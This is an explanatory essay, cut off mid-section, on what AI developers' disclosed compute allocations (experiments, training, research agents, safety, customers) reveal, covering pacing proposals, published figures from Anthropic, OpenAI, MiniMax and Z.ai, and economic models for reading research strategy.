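# What disclosed compute allocation reveals about an AI developer's research strategy

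## What a compute report contains and why overseers want it

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, own or rent huge numbers of specialised chips and divide the chips' time among tasks such as testing research ideas, training the next model, running AI agents that do part of the company's own research, studying safety and answering customers. A developer's compute allocation, or split, is the share that goes to each use over a stated period. A compute report discloses that split to the public or to a smaller group.

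Overseers ask for such reports. An overseer is anyone with a claim to judge the developer's conduct, such as a regulator, an auditor, an outside evaluator or the public. Their interest grew in 2026. According to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability R&D, the research and training that make AI systems more capable. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with the amount of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

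Overseers hope to use the compute split to learn how much of AI research is now done by AI, whether safety work is growing along with everything else, and whether a developer that promised to slow down has done so. Each question depends on a different part of the report.

### Units and totals

A single company may run Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do different amounts of work per hour. The usual way to add up their compute is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. The conversion ratio can change the calculated split between research and customers. Suppose a developer does its research on 100,000 H100s and serves its customers on 100,000 newer chips. Customers receive 67% of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75% if it counts as three. Either ratio could be honest, because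 how much faster the newer chip is depends on the job.

Reports can also measure compute in different units, such as chip-hours, which record how long a job occupied the hardware, or operations, which record how much arithmetic the hardware did. A count of operations leaves out the time chips sat idle. Reports can also differ in whose chips they count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how a research group makes outside estimates for five large developers, covers the compute each developer uses for research and for inference (running a trained model). This differs from the compute the developer owns, since some developers rent most of their capacity from cloud companies.

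The figures below are for an invented firm, the example developer. It has 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.2 billion H100-hours per quarter.

| Use of compute | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 40% | 25% |
| Final training run | 10% | 25% |
| Internal research agents | 10% | 12% |
| Safety | 5% | 5% |
| Customers | 30% | 28% |
| Idle | 5% | 5% |

### From experiment to customer

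Developers begin making a model with experiments, which are smaller runs that test ideas, generate data or prepare a final training run. A researcher who thinks a new way of filtering text will help trains one small model with it and one without, compares them, and often drops the idea. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people or AI systems propose ideas and chips test them, so the usefulness of research labour and compute each depends on how much there is of the other. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%.

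Anyone who wants to know why a developer is moving faster therefore needs to consider the compute behind its experiments. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an outside evaluator with close access to the company, credits AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration. He objects that a company has every reason to give faster researchers more compute, and that AI's contribution falls below half once the calculation includes the extra compute. A year of figures for R&D compute could do much to settle that disagreement for an outsider. The figures would have to include totals, because R&D compute grows with the fleet even when its share stays constant.

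The final training run produces the version of a model that the developer releases. It holds a large block of chips for weeks or months, so its share of compute jumps when a run starts and drops when it ends. Overseers watch this share because a large one suggests that a new model is on the way and that safety tests and safeguards will soon have to be ready. The share is a weak check on a promise to slow down. The example developer gave final training only 10% of its compute in the first quarter, but experiments took 40%, so the quarter was not slow.

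Internal research agents are AI systems that a developer runs to do its own research and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents at the company that write and run code, carry out experiments and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Running these agents uses inference compute, as answering customers' questions does.

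The agents' share of compute is the one to watch for automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose comparing it with external inference, the compute that answers customers, because a growing company uses more compute for everything. At the example developer, agents used 10 chip-hours for every 30 that went to customers in the first quarter and 12 for every 28 in the second, so the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.43. The rise hints at automation, but customer demand may have dipped, or a more efficient model may now do the same work on fewer chips. Compute is also a poor measure of how important the agents' work was. Anthropic reports a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The project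 used roughly $18,000 of compute, too little to be visible in any large developer's split.

Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying why they behave as they do, and developing ways to supervise agents. Its share of compute is meant to show whether safety keeps pace, but the figure is easy to misread because the denominator varies. The example developer's 5% is a share of all its compute. As a share of R&D compute alone (experiments, final training, agents and safety, or 65% of the total), the same work comes to 7.7%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own figure, which is a share of R&D compute and so isn't comparable to a share of total compute. Compute is also only a partial measure of safety effort, since some safety research uses many chips and some consists of a few people thinking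 through an argument, which the split doesn't show.

The next category is compute used to serve customers. This share doesn't indicate anything about safety by itself, but it matters to pacing because most proposals for a slowdown would shift compute from research to customers. An overseer who hears that a developer has cut back on research can check whether the customer share has risen correspondingly.

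Developers that serve customers also monitor for misuse, using classifiers, usually smaller models, that check traffic for attempts to do harm. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample report in which these classifiers use 4% of compute and customer traffic uses 21%, or about one chip-hour of monitoring for every five of service. If traffic doubled and the monitoring share stayed the same, an overseer would have reason to ask why, though the explanation could be as harmless as a more efficient classifier. The example developer has no separate line for this work, so an outsider would not have the information to raise the question.

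The remaining category is idle capacity, which Dean and Larsen describe as hot spares (chips kept ready to replace broken ones), downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Without this category, the shares would not add up to 100%, and a developer could leave out hours it would rather not report. The figure is also useful during a slowdown, because a developer can return idle chips to research quickly but cannot do the same with chips that serve paying customers without disappointing them.

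### What developers would have to report

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Metric 12 is the amount of compute, in operations, that a company uses for each of pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. They rate its feasibility moderate to high. Companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, so the main remaining work is sorting it into categories. They suggest using one classifier to tag jobs on the cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents. Metric 12 measures automation and has no category for safety, so an overseer who wanted to know whether safety was keeping up would need another measure as well.

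They rate the metric as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources relative to its competitors' and how productive its research is. They note that many leading companies stopped publishing even their pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some developers to disclose part of it. They therefore advise governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates, while outside groups estimate what they can from public sources. They also propose a cruder measure, Metric 13, the percentage of all R&D spending that goes on compute. It can be calculated from ordinary accounts and reveals less. The percentage rises when a developer replaces paid staff with machines, but it can rise just as easily when the developer pays for a bigger training run or chips become more expensive.

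Anthropic has publicly called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a possible lever for any future pacing effort, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Outsiders can check claims about compute in a way they can't check claims about the quality of a company's ideas, because chips are physical objects that come from very few manufacturers, sit in large buildings, and leave purchase records and electricity bills. The argument is strongest for total compute, though. A chip looks the same from outside whether it is running a safety experiment or a capability experiment, so the reported split depends on the developer's records of what each job was for. Verifying that split is a problem of bookkeeping and trust, much like those financial auditors face.

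Dean and Larsen have the most detailed plan for compute records. The company would log each job in a database with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and owner. For inference jobs, it would also log the model, the number of tokens (units of text) processed, and whether the output feeds into training. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into capability work and everything else. About every two weeks, it would publish each category's share of compute, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute.

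Under the sampling rule, 30 draws would include a disguised capability project about 96% of the time if it used a tenth of the non-capability compute, but less than half the time if it used a fiftieth. Even when a project was drawn, the public would see only the company's own description of it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and they look to heavier auditing to deal with one.

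Two sample reports illustrate the plan. In the one without pacing, capability R&D takes 66% of compute, including 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. Other customers take 19%, misuse classifiers 4%, and non-capability R&D 4%, while 7% is idle. In the paced version, capability R&D falls to 20% and customers rise to 51%. About 32 of the 46 percentage points cut from capability R&D go to customers, and 14 go to everything else.

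A report in this form is good evidence about a slowdown. It provides almost no evidence about automation, because the compute used by internal research agents is counted in the capability total along with experiments and training. Metric 12 has roughly the opposite strengths.

### Floors and caps

Some proposals go beyond disclosure and would have governments, or companies by agreement, limit how compute is divided among uses. Anthropic's examples, according to EconoTimes, included reserving compute for safety and limiting the portion open to AI research agents. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability R&D. If the example developer's research agents all work on capabilities, it spent 60% of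 its compute on them in its first quarter, so the rule would cut that share to a twelfth of its size. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause because it would leave no compute for R&D.

IFP's version of the policy is conditional. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. It would push a company's compute and talent towards customers and new applications, or towards research that makes further automation safer, only if the company crossed that threshold. IFP stresses that AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. The first of its 23 recommendations to prepare for such a policy is that companies and industry bodies publish information about trends and risks in the automation of AI research. A sensible threshold would depend on that kind of information.

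Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on R&D's share of compute would slow software progress. Cutting that share from 66% to 20%, with research labour unchanged, would leave progress at about 58% of its former speed. But internal research agents are also labour, and they run on the capped compute. If all labour shrank in proportion to compute, progress would fall to about 30% of its former speed. A given company would fall somewhere between these figures, closer to 30% the more its research depends on agents, which is another reason to report the agents' share of compute separately.

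A percentage limit on capability R&D also allows more compute as the developer's fleet grows. Cutting the example developer's share from 60% to 20% reduces its capability R&D compute from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000, but if the fleet then triples, 20% is 600,000 again. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, which avoids this problem but requires the developer to disclose an absolute number. AI Futures Project criticizes its own proposal for a different reason: a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more serious and AI systems can help with the safety research.

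### Where the categories blur

All these schemes assume that each chip-hour has one purpose, but many serve more than one. For example, a training run that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could justify filing the run under safety, under final training, or partly under each.

Most of the careful proposals for defining capability work err on the side of counting too much. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that wrongly including a harmless activity does less damage than wrongly excluding one that speeds up AI progress. They say the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they think companies should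 be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a similar rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which deals with the compute that goes into a single model. They would exempt only work that reduces risk without also improving capabilities, such as filtering abuse material out of training data, and would require the developer to justify each exemption in an itemised report.

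Counting mixed work as capability research is sensible for checking a slowdown but poorly suited to judging safety effort. The reported safety share becomes a minimum that leaves out all the mixed work, so a company that builds safety into its main training gets no credit for it. A cap on capability R&D would make this worse, because mixed safety research would have to compete with everything else for the capped chips. AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification problem by requiring companies to publish the research done under its safety minimum. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. The group would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough that it would not matter if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it later. It admits that companies would keep their best code and methods out of any project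 they had to publish, and that the safety research might suffer as a result.

Customer traffic can also contribute to research. A conversation with a customer counts as external inference while it happens, but it becomes training data if the developer keeps it and learns from it. Dean and Larsen take 2% out of the customer share for this reason. AI Futures Project describes a harder case, in which an outside firm buys access to a model, uses it to generate training data, and sends the graded results back to the developer. The chips serve a paying customer throughout, but the work improves the developer's next model. The group proposes that developers promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, with auditors or whistleblowers to catch breaches. Without a rule like this, a shift towards customers like the one in Dean and Larsen's paced report could conceal a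 good deal of research.

When an agent starts a test run on a thousand chips, its thinking counts as inference and the run counts as an experiment. Suppose that agents start half of the example developer's experiments in the first quarter. Their share of compute is 30% if the report attributes those runs to them and 10% if it does not. The lower figure measures how much compute the agents consume, and the higher one, which is arguably the better guide to automation, measures how much they direct. Dean and Larsen's database would allow either count, because each experiment's entry would identify the agent that started it.

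Without a fixed definition, developers have every reason to pick a convenient one. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. By their account, V3 had learned heavily from a stronger model, and the figure left out the cost of making that model. They also criticise industry guidelines that would count only the end-to-end training run and omit discarded branches, because a company could move much of its spending into the exempt categories. A reported compute split has the same weakness, since two companies that behave identically but categorise their compute differently could publish very different numbers. Chan and colleagues accept that Metric 12 may not allow comparison between companies at all. It may still be useful for following one company over time, as long as the company keeps categorising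 its compute the same way.

### The other readers

Nearly all the remedies for blurred categories require more detail, such as separate lines for agents and safety, absolute totals, conversion ratios, and project descriptions. Rivals would read that detail too. In the earlier example, an overseer needs only one figure to see that the developer has not slowed down, which is capability R&D's rise from 60% to 62%. The lines beneath that total show experiments falling from 40% to 25% and final training rising from 10% to 25%. A rival could infer from them that the developer has probably stopped exploring and begun to build its next model.

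The oversight value of a report is how much it improves an overseer's answer to a stated question, and its leakage is what it lets a rival or an intelligence service infer beyond what they already knew. Developers already act to limit leakage. When METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic, the company let it share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued for narrowing the gap between what the leading companies know and what the public knows.

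## The compute figures that developers have published

Anthropic acted on that argument by publishing some of its own figures in its September post, including a snapshot of how it divided one week of research compute. Wheatley notes that the post came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and that the company explained its methods so that other laboratories could take the same measurements.

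Most of the other figures became public because companies that sell shares have to publish their accounts, or because journalists saw documents that companies had prepared for investors. Researchers at Epoch AI have combined these sources with their own estimates of training costs. The resulting record is patchy and covers only Anthropic, OpenAI, and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

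### One week at Anthropic

The snapshot covers 13 to 20 July 2026, and Anthropic published it on 17 September. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute that week. News accounts conflict on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of AI R&D compute. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that 12% was safety's share of the compute within AI-driven R&D.

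If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used about twice as much compute as safety work, though the two may overlap because agents also do safety research. If IT之家 is right, safety's share was twice as high in AI-driven research as in R&D overall. The size of AI-driven research would then be unknown, but it could be at most half of R&D compute, because the safety compute inside it can't exceed the company's total safety compute. The EconoTimes version seems more likely. The two possible limits that Anthropic raised, a safety reserve and a cap on research agents, would need separate measurements. For comparison, the example developer's agents used 15% of its R&D compute in the first quarter, about twice the share used for safety.

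Anthropic published a second measure of automation alongside the compute figures, which grades research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. IT之家 reports that AI led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work reached AL5.

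On the EconoTimes reading, AI led 26% of the work but AI-driven research used only 12% of the compute. Both figures could be right, because the first is based on grading tasks and the second on counting chips. A few very large training runs led by people would lower the compute figure but barely affect the task figure. The figures also cover different months and may define AI-driven work differently.

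Anthropic regards its safety figure as conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic also cautioned against reading the share as a direct measure of total effort. This is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how much mixed work there was. If it came to a tenth of R&D compute, an equally honest company with a looser definition could have reported 16% rather than 6%.

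Both figures are shares of R&D compute, so they don't show the size of Anthropic's fleet or how much of it serves customers. They also cover a single week, which can't show a trend and may not have been typical. Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

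### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's next disclosure was its *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic reportedly spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. That implies more than $4.4 billion for R&D and less than $3 billion for serving customers.

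The nearest figures for the year before come from Epoch AI, based on reporting by the technology news outlet The Information. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI treated as the company's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated inference compute from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that delivering the service cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. It treated all of that cost as inference compute. By this estimate, serving customers accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

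These estimates and the 2026 figures together suggest that Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in six months than in all of 2025, while the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell from 40% to less than a third. The growth in R&D spending is the safer conclusion. The fall in the customer share may be smaller than it appears, because both of Epoch AI's assumptions might make the 2025 share too high. If the cost of delivering the service included anything besides compute, such as support staff, the company spent less than $2.7 billion on inference. If the training figure left out experiments, Anthropic spent more than $4.1 billion on R&D.

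The filing is more useful than the snapshot for following spending over time. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) uses figures from the filing to chart Anthropic's quarterly revenue against its compute costs from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Revenue now exceeds those costs. The filing is also useful for studying contracts for future capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers the company's spending plans, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion.

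Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, because the filing appeared 26 days after the quarter ended and did not include them in full. Mowshowitz rejects the charge, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard, that readers could work out the results in various ways anyway, and that the next amendment would probably include them. The preliminary prospectus also carries a notice that its information is incomplete and may change. The delay still matters for following the compute split, because on the day of the filing the latest half-year figures covered a period that had ended almost four months earlier.

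The bigger gap for an overseer is that a split between R&D and customers gives no separate figures for safety, internal research agents or final training. At the example developer, such a split would show R&D rising only from 65% to 67% of compute and would hide the jump in final training.

The filing has one advantage over a blog post because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to appear in places that punish misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53, then move the reports into financial disclosures or rules with serious penalties. They also expect a legal duty to prompt more internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something false. A company could still move capability work onto chips outside the report's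 scope without anyone telling an outright lie.

### The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses

To go public on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu (2026) took these amounts from the prospectuses for an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and converted Z.ai's from yuan at the average 2025 exchange rate.

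The two amounts measure slightly different things. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute from cloud companies, so its bills should cover all of it. Z.ai owns and leases some equipment, but its figure covers only the fees it paid to outside providers. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers, in which case the omission is small. The amounts also cover different periods, and neither period runs to the end of 2025.

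When the companies went public, MiniMax's compute figures were about three months old and Z.ai's about six. Their accounts gave only total R&D compute, so Denain and Wu had to estimate how much of it went to final training runs.

### OpenAI's 2024 spending

OpenAI's compute figures come from documents it showed to investors in September 2024. Journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw the documents, and Epoch AI combined their reports. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it amortised (spread across its accounts) over "multiple years".

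Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute from a yearly charge of $1 billion, which spread the cost over "multiple" years. It assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of spending. It then added this to the training figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The result is $5 billion for R&D out of about $6.8 billion overall, so inference took roughly 26%.

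These numbers are less reliable than those in the prospectuses. They include projections for the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI had no duty to correct them. Epoch AI found some support for them in other reports. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was by most accounts deeply unprofitable, which is consistent with compute spending of more than $6 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would also leave a plausible margin of about 50%.

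The inference figure in the investor documents probably excludes a good deal of customer use. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for its own products, including its Copilot assistants, and presumably pays for the chips that run them. An estimate of the total compute used to serve users of OpenAI's models would have to add Microsoft's share.

### How much goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The R&D spending totals come from the sources above. Developers don't publish the cost of their final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it for each model.

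OpenAI's largest run in the period was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used than about the number of operations they performed, so it estimated the run's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It also estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the roughly $480 million obtained by taking 9.6% of $5 billion.

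The other models required a different method, because the available evidence was an estimate of how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training took. Epoch AI converted operations into money with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a run takes 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, it needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% plausible for ordinary training, and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

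To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the number of operations. Each time, they applied one price and one utilisation to all the models. This was sensible because if chips were expensive in 2025, they were expensive for every model, so errors in the price don't cancel out when the costs are added.

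The method is weak on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The estimated cost of the same run differs by a factor of about three between the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

A developer spends money on a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu assumed a lag of one quarter. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. This assumption is rough, and matching a large run to the wrong year could change the percentage a lot at a company that trains only a few models.

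The main result, that final training runs are a minority of R&D compute spending, looks solid for all three companies. Even with the highest values for cluster size, training duration and price, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The amortisation period has a smaller effect. If OpenAI had spread its research compute costs over three years instead of two, its R&D compute spending would have been $6 billion, and final runs would have been about 8% of it.

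The differences between the companies are much less certain. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video model. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They defend the estimate as reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without those models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the cost of final runs but could not remove the research behind it from the R&D total. Any conclusion that MiniMax divides its R&D compute differently, or about what that might imply for its strategy, therefore depends largely on a rough estimate for one model.

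All three percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs' shares of operations would be higher. Engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs at OpenAI used their chips twice as fully as its other R&D work, 9.6% of the spending would have produced about 17.5% of the operations. A regulator whose rules are based on operations would need the share of operations, which nobody has published.

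### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

The table gives the main figures. The lag is the time between the end of the period and the first publication of the underlying numbers.

| Developer and source | What the total covers | Shares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own snapshot | R&D compute | Safety 6%; AI-driven research 12% (according to EconoTimes) | 13–20 July 2026 | 59 days |
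| Anthropic, share-offering filing | Compute costs | Mostly R&D; customers under a third | January–June 2026 | Almost 4 months |
| Anthropic, estimate by Epoch AI | Compute costs | R&D 60%; customers 40% | 2025 | None; press reports in December 2025 used projections |
| MiniMax, prospectus and estimate by Denain and Wu | R&D compute spending | Final training 22.6% | October 2024–September 2025 | About 3 months |
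| Z.ai, prospectus and estimate by Denain and Wu | R&D compute spending | Final training 12.3% | July 2024–June 2025 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI, estimate by Epoch AI | Compute costs | R&D 74%; customers 26% | 2024 | None; investors saw projections in September 2024 |
| OpenAI, estimate by Denain and Wu | R&D compute spending | Final training 9.6% | 2024 | As above |

No two companies in the table have figures for the same category and period. OpenAI's 26% for customers and Anthropic's 40% aren't directly comparable because they describe different years, and Epoch AI used different assumptions to interpret the press reports behind each one. OpenAI's figure also excludes Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI mentions no omissions from Anthropic's figure, but it might include costs that aren't compute.

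Totals in money also differ from totals in chip-hours. Companies pay different prices for the same chip, and a company that rents capacity pays for it whether or not the chips are in use. Cost figures therefore include idle time without showing it separately, whereas Dean and Larsen's plan gives it its own category. Costs can also be recorded in the wrong year, as OpenAI's amortised research compute was.

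The length of the period matters most for uses that vary widely over time, such as final training. A final run might take a third of the chips in one week and none in another, so accurate one-week and one-year figures for the same company could differ widely. Anthropic's snapshot avoids this problem only because it gives no separate figure for final training.

Even the disclosures of one company are hard to combine. Safety took 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in July, and R&D reportedly took most of its compute costs in the first half of the year. If R&D took 70% of the total, safety took about 4% of all compute. That estimate applies one week's share of compute to six months of costs, and assumes that "R&D" means the same thing in the September post and the filing. It also leaves out the classifiers and all the mixed work, so it could be well below the actual share.

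Standard definitions would remove part of the difficulty, but they are still only proposals. Westover and Sheffield published theirs in November, two months after Anthropic's snapshot, and offered it as one option. Denain and Wu say a shortage of reliable spending data is the main obstacle to studying more companies, and that filings for share offerings have been their best source so far. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, went public in June 2026, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. The two companies' filings should give better totals for R&D and customers, but are unlikely to separate safety work or research agents from the rest unless investors start asking for more detail.

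## Reading research priorities from the shares

Filings like these give totals and a compute report gives shares, so multiplying the two gives the amount of compute each use receives. In its first quarter, the example developer put 40% of its 1 million H100-equivalents (400,000) into experiments and 10% (100,000) into research agents. Shares mean little without totals because the leading developers are growing so fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

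To infer strategy from compute allocation, a reader has to assume that the developer is trying to get the most out of its chips. If its managers thought another thousand chips would be more useful running agents than running experiments, they would move them. Each addition usually helps less than the one before, so they would keep moving chips until the last one was worth the same in both uses. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from what they choose.

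The example developer's split implies that its managers expect the usefulness of an added chip to fall to the same level at the 400,000th chip in experiments and the 100,000th in agents. The split is easy to misread as showing that a chip is four times as useful in experiments, but the last chip should be equally useful in either.

Economic models of AI research often make this assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models a developer that divides its staff and chips to maximise research output, as a profit-maximising company would. But the chips in that model only run copies of the company's best AI system, and the paper leaves the other roles of compute to future research.

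The assumption fits some lines of a report better than others. Agents and experiments serve the same purpose, so a developer can weigh them against each other directly. Customers bring in revenue now and may hold contracts that guarantee them capacity. A developer may spend 5% on safety because it promised to, and then readers can't infer from the figure what its managers expect safety research to achieve.

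### Agents, experiments and the wage bill

Ryan Greenblatt's formula allows a more exact reading. In it, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45, where R&D compute means the chips used to test ideas and labour includes AI as well as people. Greenblatt set out the model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By that post's definition, AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy to give up its AI systems and instead have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes.

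The exponents measure how strongly progress responds to each input. Adding 1% to labour gives about 0.55% more progress, and adding 1% to compute gives about 0.45% more. An extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one. A dollar of labour therefore raises progress in proportion to 0.55 ÷ labour spending, and a dollar of compute in proportion to 0.45 ÷ compute spending. A company that wants the most progress for its money shifts dollars until the two are equal, which gives:

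Labour spending ÷ compute spending = 0.55 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.22

Under this formula, a cost-minimising company spends 55% of its research budget on labour and 45% on experiments, whatever wages and chips cost.

The example developer's compute split leaves out its researchers' pay, so it understates labour's share of research spending. At $2 per H100-hour, the company's compute costs $4.4 billion a quarter. In the first quarter, experiments cost $1.76 billion and agents $440 million. A reader who counted only the agents as labour would put labour at 20% of research spending, and might conclude that experiments matter four times as much to the company's progress as labour does.

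| Research staff's pay per quarter | Labour's share of research spending (staff plus agents) |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| $0.5 billion | 35% |
| $1 billion | 45% |
| $1.7 billion | 55% |
| $3 billion | 66% |

The same compute split is consistent with every row. It fits Greenblatt's exponents only if the company pays its research staff about $1.7 billion a quarter, equivalent to 5,000 people at nearly $1.4 million a year each, and the report lists agents separately. If the report counted agents as ordinary R&D compute, labour's share in the Greenblatt row would be 44% instead of 55%.

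Outsiders rarely know what an AI developer spends on staff. Epoch AI could separate staff costs from compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the division of R&D spending among people, data, experiments and inference for research as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI research is speeding itself up, and asks companies to publish this breakdown. A company report with all four figures would be much easier to interpret than one that covers only compute.

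### When agents and experiments depend on each other

Even with the wage bill, the calculation depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is exactly 1. For other constant values, the rule becomes:

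Labour spending ÷ compute spending = constant × (price of labour ÷ price of compute)^(1 − σ)

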